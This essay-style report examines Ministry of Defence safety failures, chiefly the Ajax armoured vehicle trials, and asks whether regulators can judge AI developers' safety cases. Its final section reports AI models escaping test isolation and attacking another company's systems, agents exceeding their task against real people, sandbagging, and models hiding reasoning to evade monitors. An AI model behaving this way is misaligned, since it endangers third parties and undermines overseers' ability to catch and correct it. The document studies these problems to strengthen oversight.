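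A nuclear regulator could have ordered a licensee to stop in these circumstances. The defence reform went ahead, but the ministry used the assessment to guide later stages. In 2026 the DSA praised the work officials had done before the new model took effect, but found that the new routes for reporting risks, funding safety work and checking it were largely untested. The senior committee responsible for safety had also taken little visible collective action on the DSA's previous report.

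At the same time, the ministry was trying to save money on its civilian staff. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for civil service costs to be cut by at least 10 per cent by 2030. Like the Defence Logistics Organisation's targets, this one does not specify which engineers to keep. Managers who need quick savings may prefer to leave vacancies unfilled. The ministry then loses the posts of whoever happens to leave, and those may be the people whose skills are most valuable to other employers.

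The DSA listed recruitment freezes among the causes of the shortage of qualified people. A pause in recruitment had already left the Defence Infrastructure Organisation, which looks after the ministry's land and buildings, less able to check safety and oversee contractors. The DSA asked for enough people in "safety-critical" roles to match the risks that defence is running, rather than for every engineer to be exempt from the savings. The ministry would therefore have to identify those roles before deciding where to cut. Nuclear sites identify such roles when they draw up a baseline.

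The ministry has also changed who is accountable for safety. The Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, now leads on safety under a clearer arrangement than before. In a safety operating model dated 1 September 2026, the Ministry of Defence (2026) limited the title of executive duty holder to leaders formally appointed for a specific activity. The DSA had urged caution over changes to duty holding because the existing system had developed partly in response to accidents and inquiries. Clearer accountability may encourage leaders to ask for expert advice, but the ministry will still need experts to give it.

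DE&S remains an executive agency for the time being. Its staff have kept their terms of employment, and the freedoms it gained in 2014 still apply within its old boundary. The ministry has not decided what freedoms the whole group needs, or whether DE&S will keep its status in the longer term. Until the ministry decides, an engineer considering a job there cannot be sure how long the special terms will last.

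## What did the Ajax armoured vehicle show about the MoD's review of safety?

The MoD signed the first contract for its Ajax armoured vehicles in July 2010, nine months after Haddon-Cave published his Nimrod inquiry. Ajax is a fair test of whether the ministry could apply the lessons of that accident to new equipment. Ten years after the contract, soldiers were testing the vehicles even though the ministry's scientists had warned that the noise and vibration might be excessive.

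Two investigators have reconstructed what happened. David King, then the MoD's director of health and safety, led an internal team that spent about three weeks gathering evidence for the ministry's *HS&EP Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021). The barrister Clive Sheldon then spent a year studying how warnings had passed through the ministry, and published his findings in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023). His terms of reference excluded the manufacturer's conduct, so his account is almost entirely about the MoD.

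### The vehicle and the contract

Ajax is a family of six types of tracked vehicle. One has a turret with a 40 mm cannon, and the others carry troops, serve as command posts, scout for engineers, or recover and repair other vehicles. They were to replace vehicles more than 40 years old. General Dynamics Land Systems UK, part of an American defence group, won the design contract. In September 2014 the MoD also ordered 589 vehicles, before the company had finished proving the design. The early order secured £600 million of savings and a £125 million discount, but the factory would be building vehicles while trials could still find fundamental faults.

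The contract had a fixed price, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), but its standard for noise and vibration was much less definite. It required the vehicles to comply with two sets of workplace regulations from 2005, which limit a worker's daily exposure to noise and vibration but do not specify how loud or rough an armoured vehicle may be. King thought the regulations were not detailed enough for this purpose, and found that the MoD had no standard of its own. DE&S staff told Sheldon that the vague requirement made it harder to hold the company to account.

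The legal limit for daily noise exposure is 87 decibels at the ear. King reported maximum levels in the vehicles of about 117 decibels, which is 1,000 times as much sound energy. At that level, a soldier with unprotected ears would reach the daily limit in about 29 seconds. The crews' safety therefore depended on how much noise their headsets blocked and how long they stayed inside.

### A calculator instead of measurements

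The MoD relied on a calculator that General Dynamics supplied to set those times. The user entered conditions such as speed and terrain, and the calculator gave the longest time a crew could safely spend in the vehicle. King found that it was based on a fairly small set of data, mostly from the company, and left out some of the noise that reached the crews.

Small errors in such a tool can matter a great deal because, under the usual method for vibration, the permitted exposure time falls with the square of the vibration's strength. If the calculator uses a figure that is half the true vibration, a soldier allowed four hours of exposure will reach the legal limit after one.

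The MoD could have checked the calculator by putting instruments in the vehicles, but it relied on the results without first doing so. In December 2021 the government acknowledged that the MoD's safety cases had used company calculations that nobody had independently assured, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th December 2021* (2021).

### Five years of warnings

DE&S had hired specialists from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research body that stayed in government when QinetiQ left. The specialists had raised concerns about vibration in their quarterly reports since 2014. General Dynamics issued internal safety notices about noise in 2014 and 2016, but said existing precautions were adequate.

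In December 2018, after soldiers suffered motion sickness in company trials, DE&S issued a safety notice about vibration. In it, DE&S told users to rely on the calculator for the time being and said the long-term answer was to improve the design. King saw no evidence that anyone installed an engineering solution while soldiers were using the vehicles.

By September 2019 Dstl was reporting that DE&S had accepted the calculator, although Dstl thought nobody had fully validated it. That month the Army's safety advisers wrote that Ajax was "NOT DEMONSTRABLY SAFE". They were worried about its electronics, software and power systems, among other things, but did not mention noise or vibration. Noise and vibration were part of a long list of hazards, which made them easier to overlook at the time than they seem now.

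Senior members of the project team told Sheldon that Dstl's specialists were "overly perfectionist" and seemed to believe they held a "red card", when their role was only to advise. The DE&S project manager, who was responsible for delivering the vehicles, also held the delegated authority for their safety. The leader of the Nimrod team had combined similar roles.

### Signing an unproven safety case

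The safety case for an army vehicle has three parts. The first sets the safety requirements, the second argues that the design is safe, and the third argues that the Army can operate the vehicle safely. On 4 December 2019 General Dynamics and DE&S signed the second part for an early version of Ares, the troop carrier. The document was the 20th draft and was 13 months late.

They stated in it that the vehicle was "not yet fully evidenced as Safe by Design" and that 22 hazards needed more evidence. Limits on how soldiers used the vehicle were supposed to keep it safe in the meantime. This was more honest than the Nimrod safety case, because any reader could see that evidence was missing. But the limits for noise and vibration came from the calculator, and Dstl did not support signing even on these terms.

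DE&S argued that it could go ahead because these early vehicles would never go to war, their first users would be expert trials crews, and the team could relax the restrictions as evidence accumulated. That reasoning works only if the size of the hazard is known, as with a vehicle that is unstable above a certain speed. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the restrictions are strict enough.

The team was also under what witnesses called "massive pressure" to move the programme on, and felt unable to insist on further company trials. Yet under a renegotiated contract, the ministry could withhold payments if General Dynamics missed critical milestones, and DE&S believed that the company had done so. The project's commercial lead strongly recommended withholding the money. To keep the project moving, senior officials instead paid about 42 per cent of what the company had requested.

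That month Dstl's specialists asked the head of their division to consider withdrawing from the project. The division head decided that Dstl would have more influence if it stayed, and told the team to keep a thorough log of its advice. Nobody told DE&S about the discussion. Dstl could not veto the safety case, but the people signing it would have found a public withdrawal hard to ignore.

### The trials of 2020

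The Army's trials unit at Bovington started rehearsing in the vehicles in late 2019. Vibration exceeded the legal limit on each of the first three days. In December the unit warned that it would "knowingly expose soldiers" to vibration it believed was excessive. Its commanding officer compared the plan to sending people onto the roof at Chernobyl, with time limits as the main protection against a hazard nobody had quantified.

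On 27 January 2020 Dstl sent DE&S a formal letter warning that the calculator might underestimate both noise and vibration. General Dynamics later told Sheldon that Dstl had wrongly believed some data were missing. In February the commanding officer recommended against holding the trials under the existing controls and called the use of the company's unverified data "unethical".

Members of the project team replied that the crews' reports were only anecdotal and that they needed the trials to obtain proper evidence. This was reasonable as long as the vehicles carried instruments. At a meeting on 25 February, DE&S engineers told the commanding officer that the calculator drew on two years of data and that General Dynamics had promised to install instruments. He accepted the arrangements the next day. The trials began on 9 March without the instruments, so they exposed soldiers to the hazard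 without providing the measurements meant to justify the trials.

The pandemic halted the trials two weeks later. During the pause, some of the Army's safety advisers went outside their chain of command to the land safety regulator, part of the Defence Safety Authority. The regulator's staff wrote a report listing 11 issues, starting with vibration, and called for an immediate stop pending a review and a safety audit. They issued it on 6 May and withdrew it the next day. King attributes the withdrawal to concerns about the quality of the evidence and a lack of consultation.

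The trials resumed on 22 June. In July five soldiers went to the medical centre with possible vibration symptoms, and in August three more went with possible hearing loss. That summer DE&S and the Army signed the third part of the safety case, which allowed a regular unit, the Household Cavalry Regiment, to begin training.

DE&S then commissioned the Institute of Naval Medicine to measure the noise and vibration. In September the institute suggested cutting the maximum speed from 30 to 20 kilometres per hour, but nobody did so. On 18 September Dstl reported an apparent error in the calculator, which meant that crews were hearing far more noise than anyone had thought. The Household Cavalry began its conversion training three days later and continued until 6 November. After further noise tests, the Army banned driving the vehicles on 9 November.

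In its full report in December, the institute concluded that in the worst case a soldier might exceed the limit for whole-body vibration in about an hour. Trials resumed in early 2021 under new restrictions, but more soldiers reported symptoms, and the MoD stopped all use of the vehicles on 25 June.

### How many soldiers did Ajax harm?

By 9 December 2021 the ministry had identified 310 people whom Ajax had exposed to noise and vibration:

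| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Returned to duty with no effect on their health | 238 |
| Had declined or not yet attended an assessment | 40 |
| Still under specialist care | 17 |
| Advised to limit their exposure to noise in the long term | 11 |
| Discharged, some for reasons related to hearing loss | 4 |

Seven of the 11 people advised to limit their exposure had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. King thought the vehicles might have contributed to the hearing loss but could not establish that they had caused it. Nobody had left the forces or had their medical grade changed because of vibration.

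Poor reporting had hidden the pattern. The trials unit's own spreadsheet recorded 75 cases of symptoms or possible injury between June 2020 and June 2021, but the Army's central reporting office had received reports of only 12 incidents by November 2020. The joint safety panel's minutes from the winter of 2019–20 recorded twisted ankles and trapped fingers but no possible injuries from noise or vibration. Company crews also insisted that they had not experienced noise or vibration problems. One possible reason for the difference is that the soldiers had switched from the company's headsets to the Army's standard ones in October 2019.

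### Who knew, and who could stop the trials?

The table is based on the evidence in both reports.

| Who | What they knew by spring 2020 | Power over the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Dstl specialists | The calculator might underestimate the danger | Could only advise |
| The Army's safety advisers | Shared many of Dstl's doubts | Could only advise |
| Commanding officer of the trials unit | Crews felt strong vibration, and the company's data were unverified | Could refuse to accept the risk, but agreed after reassurance |
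| The land safety regulator's staff | Had read documents describing 11 serious concerns | Called for a stop, then withdrew the report |
| DE&S project manager | Knew of the dispute between Dstl and the company | Signed the safety case for DE&S |
| Senior responsible owner, the officer accountable for the programme | The design was not proven safe, but not how serious the vibration was | Could halt the trials, and did so that November |
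| Ministers | Nothing about noise or vibration | Could halt the programme |

King found that programme staff in DE&S and the Army lacked the experience to understand noise and vibration in depth. The Army had closed its working group on the subject in 2018. The programme also had five senior responsible owners in 11 years, and four of its most important posts changed hands between April 2019 and February 2020.

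Other expertise was available but had too little influence. The Army had a monitoring team with considerable knowledge of noise and vibration, but Army staff asked others instead. DE&S discouraged Dstl from sharing its technical concerns directly with the Army's safety advisers. King found that DE&S's advice to the Army did not accurately reflect the experts' opinion, which allowed the trials to continue when they should have stopped.

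The ministry also depended on the contractor for the evidence that would have settled the argument. General Dynamics supplied the calculator, most of its data, and the test results in the safety case. It was also responsible for installing the instruments that never arrived.

Of these problems, the failure to act on available expertise probably did the most damage, because DE&S had the crucial warning in writing nine months before the ban. But gaps in the project team's own knowledge made this failure more likely. The team had to choose between two technical opinions, and acting on one of them would delay the programme. If the team had known more about vibration, it could have judged for itself whether Dstl was being perfectionist.

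### Culture or organisation?

King blamed both the armed forces' attitude to harm and weaknesses in how the ministry buys equipment. The Army tacitly expected soldiers to put up with vibration, and the ministry did not give safety the same weight as cost, schedule and military performance. For example, the official scrutiny of the 2014 order covered affordability and schedule in separate sections but gave no details on safety.

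Sheldon found no misconduct. He described rivalry between organisations, unclear responsibilities, and managers who tried to solve problems themselves without telling their superiors. He also criticised the fixation on declaring the first vehicles ready by July 2020. The Army's programme director put the chance of meeting that date at 30 per cent in July 2019 and 10 per cent that September, while head office was told in reports that the date was "challenging" but "achievable".

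Both explanations fit the evidence, but a reluctance to speak up can't be the whole problem, because the trials unit, Dstl and the Army's safety advisers all put their concerns in writing, sometimes very bluntly. These warnings were passed up more slowly than news of missed deadlines. On 8 January 2020 the project manager sent senior leaders a brief on the missed deadlines, and within about three weeks the head of DE&S had heard about the problem and written to the chief executive of General Dynamics. Dstl's letter about the calculator went to DE&S engineers on 27 January, but by March the full concerns about noise and vibration had got no further than one-star level, equivalent to a brigadier.

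Sheldon thought the brief succeeded partly because it was a formal, clearly structured document, and he recommended that staff write more of them. But its subject must have helped too, because senior leaders were already judging the project by its deadlines rather than by the risk of injury.

The government accepted 15 of Sheldon's 24 recommendations and the other nine in principle, according to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*. Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review* reports that the ministry promised to monitor noise and vibration in real time in future trials, and said that briefings should include dissenting views. The Army had already set aside a day in February 2023 for every team to discuss how to challenge decisions safely, as the government told the House of Commons Defence Committee.

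By then the ministry believed it had a workable solution to the noise and vibration. On 15 June 2023, the day the government published Sheldon's review, the ministry announced that the Household Cavalry had become the first part of the Army to begin field training on Ajax, according to Defense News' *Britain's Ajax program involved systemic and institutional failures* (2023).

### Exercise Titan Storm and the second investigation

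In late 2025 the MoD declared the first Ajax squadron ready for operations. That November, 35 service personnel reported noise and vibration symptoms during a training exercise called Titan Storm. The defence minister, Luke Pollard, stopped all training with the vehicles, and in December he also halted trials and testing after another incident involving a soldier.

Markson (2026) reported in *'Angry is an understatement'* that in January Pollard withdrew the declaration that Ajax was ready and removed the senior responsible owner. An initial review had found that safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level", and Pollard said that briefings to ministers had not covered the full range of risks. He also allowed trials to resume. By June the ministry was planning to use a small number of existing vehicles under tight controls as the first step towards an improved Ajax, according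 to Lrytas' *Dešimtmetį trunkančios bėdos* (2026).

The government published a fuller investigation on 30 November 2026. Mechanical engineer Jonathan Simcock led it, according to Novinky's *Britská obrněná vozidla Ajax dál pronásledují problémy s kvalitou a bezpečností* (2026). He found that the MoD had declared Ajax ready too early, and that there had been serious failures in quality, safety, assurance and listening to staff, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). He found no evidence that leaders had deliberately hidden safety concerns from ministers, and pointed to optimism and poor communication instead. The ministry accepted the findings. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands the Army's land forces, said "we did not listen well enough".

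These conclusions are very close to Sheldon's, even though they came three years after the ministry had promised to change. The ministry had become quicker to react to symptoms. In 2020 the Army took four months to ban driving after the first soldiers went to the medical centre, whereas in 2025 the pause came in the same month as the exercise. But the ministry was still poor at judging beforehand whether the vehicle was ready.

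The repairs also came late. In 2021, King had listed track tension among the sources of noise and vibration. On the day Simcock's review appeared, the ministry approved another £2.2 billion, mainly to maintain and operate the fleet, but also for an automatic track tensioner and more comfortable crew positions. The improvements still have to pass trials. The total cost has risen to £8.5 billion, or more than £14 million per vehicle (Lynch, 2026, *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*). Soldiers have resumed limited training, and General Dynamics reports to Pollard's office on quality every 30 days.

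### Would a right to stop the trials have helped?

Several people on the customer's side properly examined the safety case for Ajax, whereas hardly anyone had done so for Nimrod. This still did not protect the soldiers, because none of those people could insist on an answer. Employing good specialists does not make an organisation an intelligent customer if the person accepting the work can ignore them.

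Giving Dstl a veto over the whole safety case would have had drawbacks. Dstl had doubts about many parts of the vehicle, and specialists who don't bear the consequences of delay may keep asking for more evidence. Someone has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Sheldon did not think the ministry needed a wholesale reorganisation, and preferred many small improvements.

A narrower power might have been enough, such as the right to prevent a trial from starting until the vehicles carried working instruments. The delay could have been short. The Institute of Naval Medicine started its tests on 10 August 2020 and issued preliminary findings on 10 September. If DE&S had commissioned those tests as soon as it received Dstl's letter, it could have had similar findings before the trials began. The findings were inconclusive at first, but they would have given the commanding officer better information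 than the company's calculator did.

The right to stop a trial is also of little use without the facts. The commanding officer could have refused to accept the risk, but he relied on the project team's assurances about the data. Ministers could have stopped the programme at any time, but nobody told them about the problem until November 2020. The power to stop a trial or programme needs to belong to someone who can examine the evidence directly and is not responsible for the schedule.

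For military aircraft and ships, independent certification provides some of this protection. King found no equivalent for land vehicles, and found that the land regulator did much less checking. He recommended giving the land regulator the resources to meet the standard set by the Military Aviation Authority. Such a regulator would sometimes delay useful equipment, but Ajax missed its July 2020 deadline even though the trials were rushed, and more than six years later the Army still has no Ajax squadron cleared for operations.

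## Can governments judge the safety cases of AI developers?

A government that regulates AI is usually not a customer of the company it checks, so its position is much like a nuclear inspector's. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a nuclear licensee to understand its own plant, then tests whether it does. An AI regulator would have to do the same with a company that designs, trains and runs a model and writes the argument that the model is safe.

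The developer also holds nearly everything a reviewer would need, including the model, its training records and the test results, and employs most of the people who can interpret them. An MoD engineer who doubts a contractor's drawing can inspect the aircraft. An AI model, however, is a very large file of numbers on the developer's computers, and an official can examine it only if the developer agrees or the law gives a right of access. Even then, nobody can yet reliably predict from the numbers how the model will behave.

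### What developers must show, and to whom

OpenAI has gone some way towards adopting safety cases voluntarily, but it writes them itself and decides whether they are good enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers of the most capable models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

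The European Union has much stronger legal powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models may pose "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Developers that follow its safety chapter send a report on each such model to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report explains how the developer assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable, which makes it close to a safety case. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May 2026 for meeting these duties and California's.

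Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but the AI Office then has to judge its safety argument in whatever form the company chooses.

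Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But a developer does not need the office's approval to release a model, so the public may already be using it while officials are reading the report. The office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". That is sensible when rules are new, but officials need to know what to ask a company that knows far more than they do.

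A report written for a model's release may also come too late. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging earlier, during development itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an example in which the company's models, during internal tests of their hacking ability, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released, but it covers models used internally only in some cases.

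California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to TensorFeed. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. State officials can read the framework like anyone else, but the companies do not need their approval to release a model. OpenAI has backed four other California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

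At federal level, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance.

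The accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. It also has no clear penalties and does not define the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to cover, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The published commitments do not provide for officials to review the auditors' findings. Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditors will face the usual pressures on paid advisers.

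| Arrangement | What the developer produces | Who in government reviews it | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal rules | Safety cases and reviews before staff use and release | Nobody has to | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk | EU AI Office | No prior approval, but can require changes, impose fines and seek withdrawal |
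| California Senate Bill 53 | A published safety framework | Nobody has to approve it | None before release |
| White House accord | An internal safety team, an outside auditor and control standards | Nobody, under the published commitments | None |
| Testing by UK AISI | Access to the model, by agreement | UK AISI | None |

Only the EU AI Office has both a duty to supervise developers' safety arguments and a legal power to act on what it finds. Its ability to use that power depends on its staff.

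### The reviewers and their resources

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office also promotes AI in industry and research, so many of its staff do not review models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules, one of which is the safety unit.

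By September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code of practice, so the two units have fewer than three people per signatory, including the lawyers. Most signatories probably need little attention, but inspecting even one company thoroughly takes a lot of people. The main team in the British Energy audit had eleven inspectors, equivalent to about 15 per cent of the AI Office's enforcement staff.

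The European Commission hopes to add about 40 posts in 2027. Its recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), shows that it has a good idea of the skills it needs. The notice lists ten kinds of technologist, including people who can test models, study their internal workings, secure them against theft and audit them. British Energy, by contrast, had never defined the range of skills it needed to keep. However, the Commission is also inviting lawyers, paralegals and operations staff to apply for the same 40 posts, and it may postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short.

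The new staff will start on one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to six years in total. Once hiring and departures even out, the office will lose six or seven of the 40 each year even if everyone stays as long as the rules allow. They will leave just as they have become experienced, and some will have good reason to join the companies they used to supervise.

The EU AI Office pays much less than leading AI companies. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, its job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed lightly, while technical staff at those companies could easily earn seven figures. The office can hire only EU citizens, and hiring takes months. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By the summer of 2026, the office had appointed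 Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting.

UK AISI has grown faster than the EU's AI Office. The government set it up in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and freed it from much of the civil service's bureaucracy. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It pays more than typical civil service posts and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. By December it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, and the government called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world (UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025)).

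| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 (2026), with 71 in the two enforcement units | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Technical staff | Most of a safety unit of over 40 | About 90 |
| Funding reported in 2025 | €46.5 million | £100 million at its launch |
| Pay | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 advertisements | Above typical civil service pay |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
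| Access to models | A legal right since August 2026 | By agreement with developers |

The institute has no power to make a developer change anything, and says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements". Like the Dstl scientists who warned about the Ajax armoured vehicle, it can only advise. The AI Office has the power to require changes but has fewer experts. If the two worked on the same model, the institute's testers could provide the technical judgement and the office could act on it, but a developer that has voluntarily given the institute access might become less willing to do so.

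Voluntary access also gives the institute a reason to avoid upsetting developers. The institute shares its findings with them so that they can strengthen their safeguards, which makes models safer and gives the companies a reason to keep co-operating. But a company that dislikes a finding could give the testers less time with its next model, even though it can't sack the institute as it could a paid adviser.

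UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which UK AISI now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department, and has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. A different body, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, set the December deadlines. The companies will communicate with that task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Faisal. This is convenient for both sides, but officials who hear from six companies through one industry body may learn less about how their practices differ.

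### "The model failed all 50 tests"

A hypothetical developer wants to release a new model. Its safety case includes the claim that the model cannot break into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. As evidence, the developer reports that the model attempted 50 realistic hacking tasks and failed every one. The developer's report describes each task and gives the score, and a reviewer with no knowledge of AI would probably accept it.

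A developer's report that its model failed all 50 test tasks might not reassure a statistician. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 100 has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all 50, yet someone who could run it 500 times would almost certainly see it succeed at least once. The developer's result therefore rules out frequent success, but the model could still succeed often enough to be dangerous. To judge that risk, the reviewer needs to know how many times an attacker could repeat the attempt.

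Next, the reviewer should find out whether the tasks were solvable. Suppose that setup errors made 20 of the 50 impossible. Only 30 real attempts remain, and the chance that the same model fails them all rises to 74 per cent. A good report would record that a human expert had completed each task. The reviewer may still need to try a few, because a test can be broken even when its description looks sensible.

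How hard the testers tried also matters. A model may fail a task with basic tools and an hour to work, and succeed with better tools and a day. OpenAI first said that its Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's own safety rules. On 1 September 2026, after further tests, it announced that Astra did (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). The first assessment was suitably cautious, but a developer in more of a hurry could have stopped testing then and written that it had not established that the model had this ability. A reviewer has to judge whether the testers tried as hard as a determined user would, which takes someone who has tested models and knows what a serious attempt involves.

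A model might also have failed because it refused the task. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a test of the released version may measure the model's willingness more than its ability. This is why OpenAI reduced the safeguards on its models for its internal hacking tests. If the hypothetical developer tested only the version with safeguards, its result supports a different claim, that the safeguards worked on 50 occasions, and the developer needs to say so in the safety case.

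A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found in its December 2025 trends report that models could sometimes do this when told to, but found no evidence that they did it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). UK AISI also published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging in December 2025. The finding is reassuring about the models of 2025, but models can change a lot in a year. A reviewer in December 2026 should ask how the developer checked this model for sandbagging and how reliable the check was.

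A test may be well run but poorly matched to how the model will be used. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built to work on long tasks, and it behaved in ways that none of the tests before deployment had captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited use. If the 50 hacking tasks each took an hour and customers will leave the model running for a week, the reviewer should ask for longer tasks.

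Finally, test results soon go out of date. UK AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. If it doubles every four months, models will complete tasks eight times as long after a year. A developer therefore can't use this year's tests to argue that next year's model is safe.

A reviewer can do the statistics from the report alone, but needs the test records to answer most of the other questions, and probably needs the model too to judge the testers' effort. UK AISI tests models routinely, so it could give a good answer to the British Energy auditors' question about when a team last did the work itself.

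The reviewer has one advantage over the developer, because a single success would disprove the developer's claim. Five experienced testers with better tools and more time, working for a week on the ten most promising tasks, could test the claim better than a hundred pages of written questions. If they also failed, the claim would be more credible but still unproven.

Such testing needs tight security. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. A government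 that relies on one expert team to check developers' safety claims has nobody to check them while that team is fixing its own test systems.

### When the argument depends on monitoring

OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks a dangerous hacking ability. Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue in the safety case that safeguards will prevent misuse, that the model will behave as intended, or that somebody will catch it if it does not.

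Catching it usually means monitoring. Developers commonly use one AI model to read the actions another takes and the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that this kind of oversight could weaken as AI developed. The institute then used its own tests of new models to track the properties that make monitoring possible.

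*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published by UK AISI on 2 December 2026, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This weakens any safety case that relies on a monitor. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), says that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when they are asked to. When testers told models to escape in simulated exercises, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to avoid detection by a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace monitoring models' written reasoning.

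These results concern what models can do when asked, not how often they would do it unprompted. The developer still has to address them, because a safety case usually needs the monitor to work even if the model tries to evade it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's safety case says its monitor catches 95 per cent of serious misbehaviour, a figure the developer measured on last spring's model. If the new model writes out less of its reasoning and the monitor catches only 80 per cent, it will miss 20 incidents in every 100 instead of 5. Nothing in the safety case would look wrong, because the 95 per cent was accurate when the developer measured it. A reviewer who had read the institute's report would ask which model the figure came from, and whether the monitor could see the model's reasoning or only its actions.

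Methods for testing monitors are also less settled than methods for testing brakes. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A reviewer may therefore find that the developer used the best available method but still not know how far to trust the result.

### Do safety cases suit AI at all?

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour. An AI developer may be arguing about behaviour that no earlier model was capable of, without anything like the century of experience with metal fatigue that an aircraft designer can rely on.

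*DesCert*, the certification study that discussed the Nimrod, raised a more general objection to safety cases that try to cover every possible failure. It preferred simple requirements that a reviewer can check, such as keeping the Nimrod's fuel away from sources of ignition. Some AI safeguards can be checked in a similar way. OpenAI says its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An inspector could test both claims with a network engineer and a stopwatch, without needing a theory of the model's goals.

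But simple requirements cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. A ban on internet access during training, for example, does not limit what a model does after release, when customers will want to connect it to the internet. In a safety case, the developer must explain why its precautions are enough together, and a reviewer can then look for what is missing. If a developer had to list all the hazards it had not yet resolved, officials could at least count them.

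If governments require safety cases before anyone can write them well, companies may produce long documents that look complete and falsely reassure officials. The Nimrod's safety case reassured people who already believed the aircraft was safe. A more useful first version might be short, admit which claims rest on weak evidence, and expire when the developer changes the model. But the Ajax safety case admitted its gaps and the trials went ahead anyway, so admitting weak evidence will protect people only if someone can reject the safety case.

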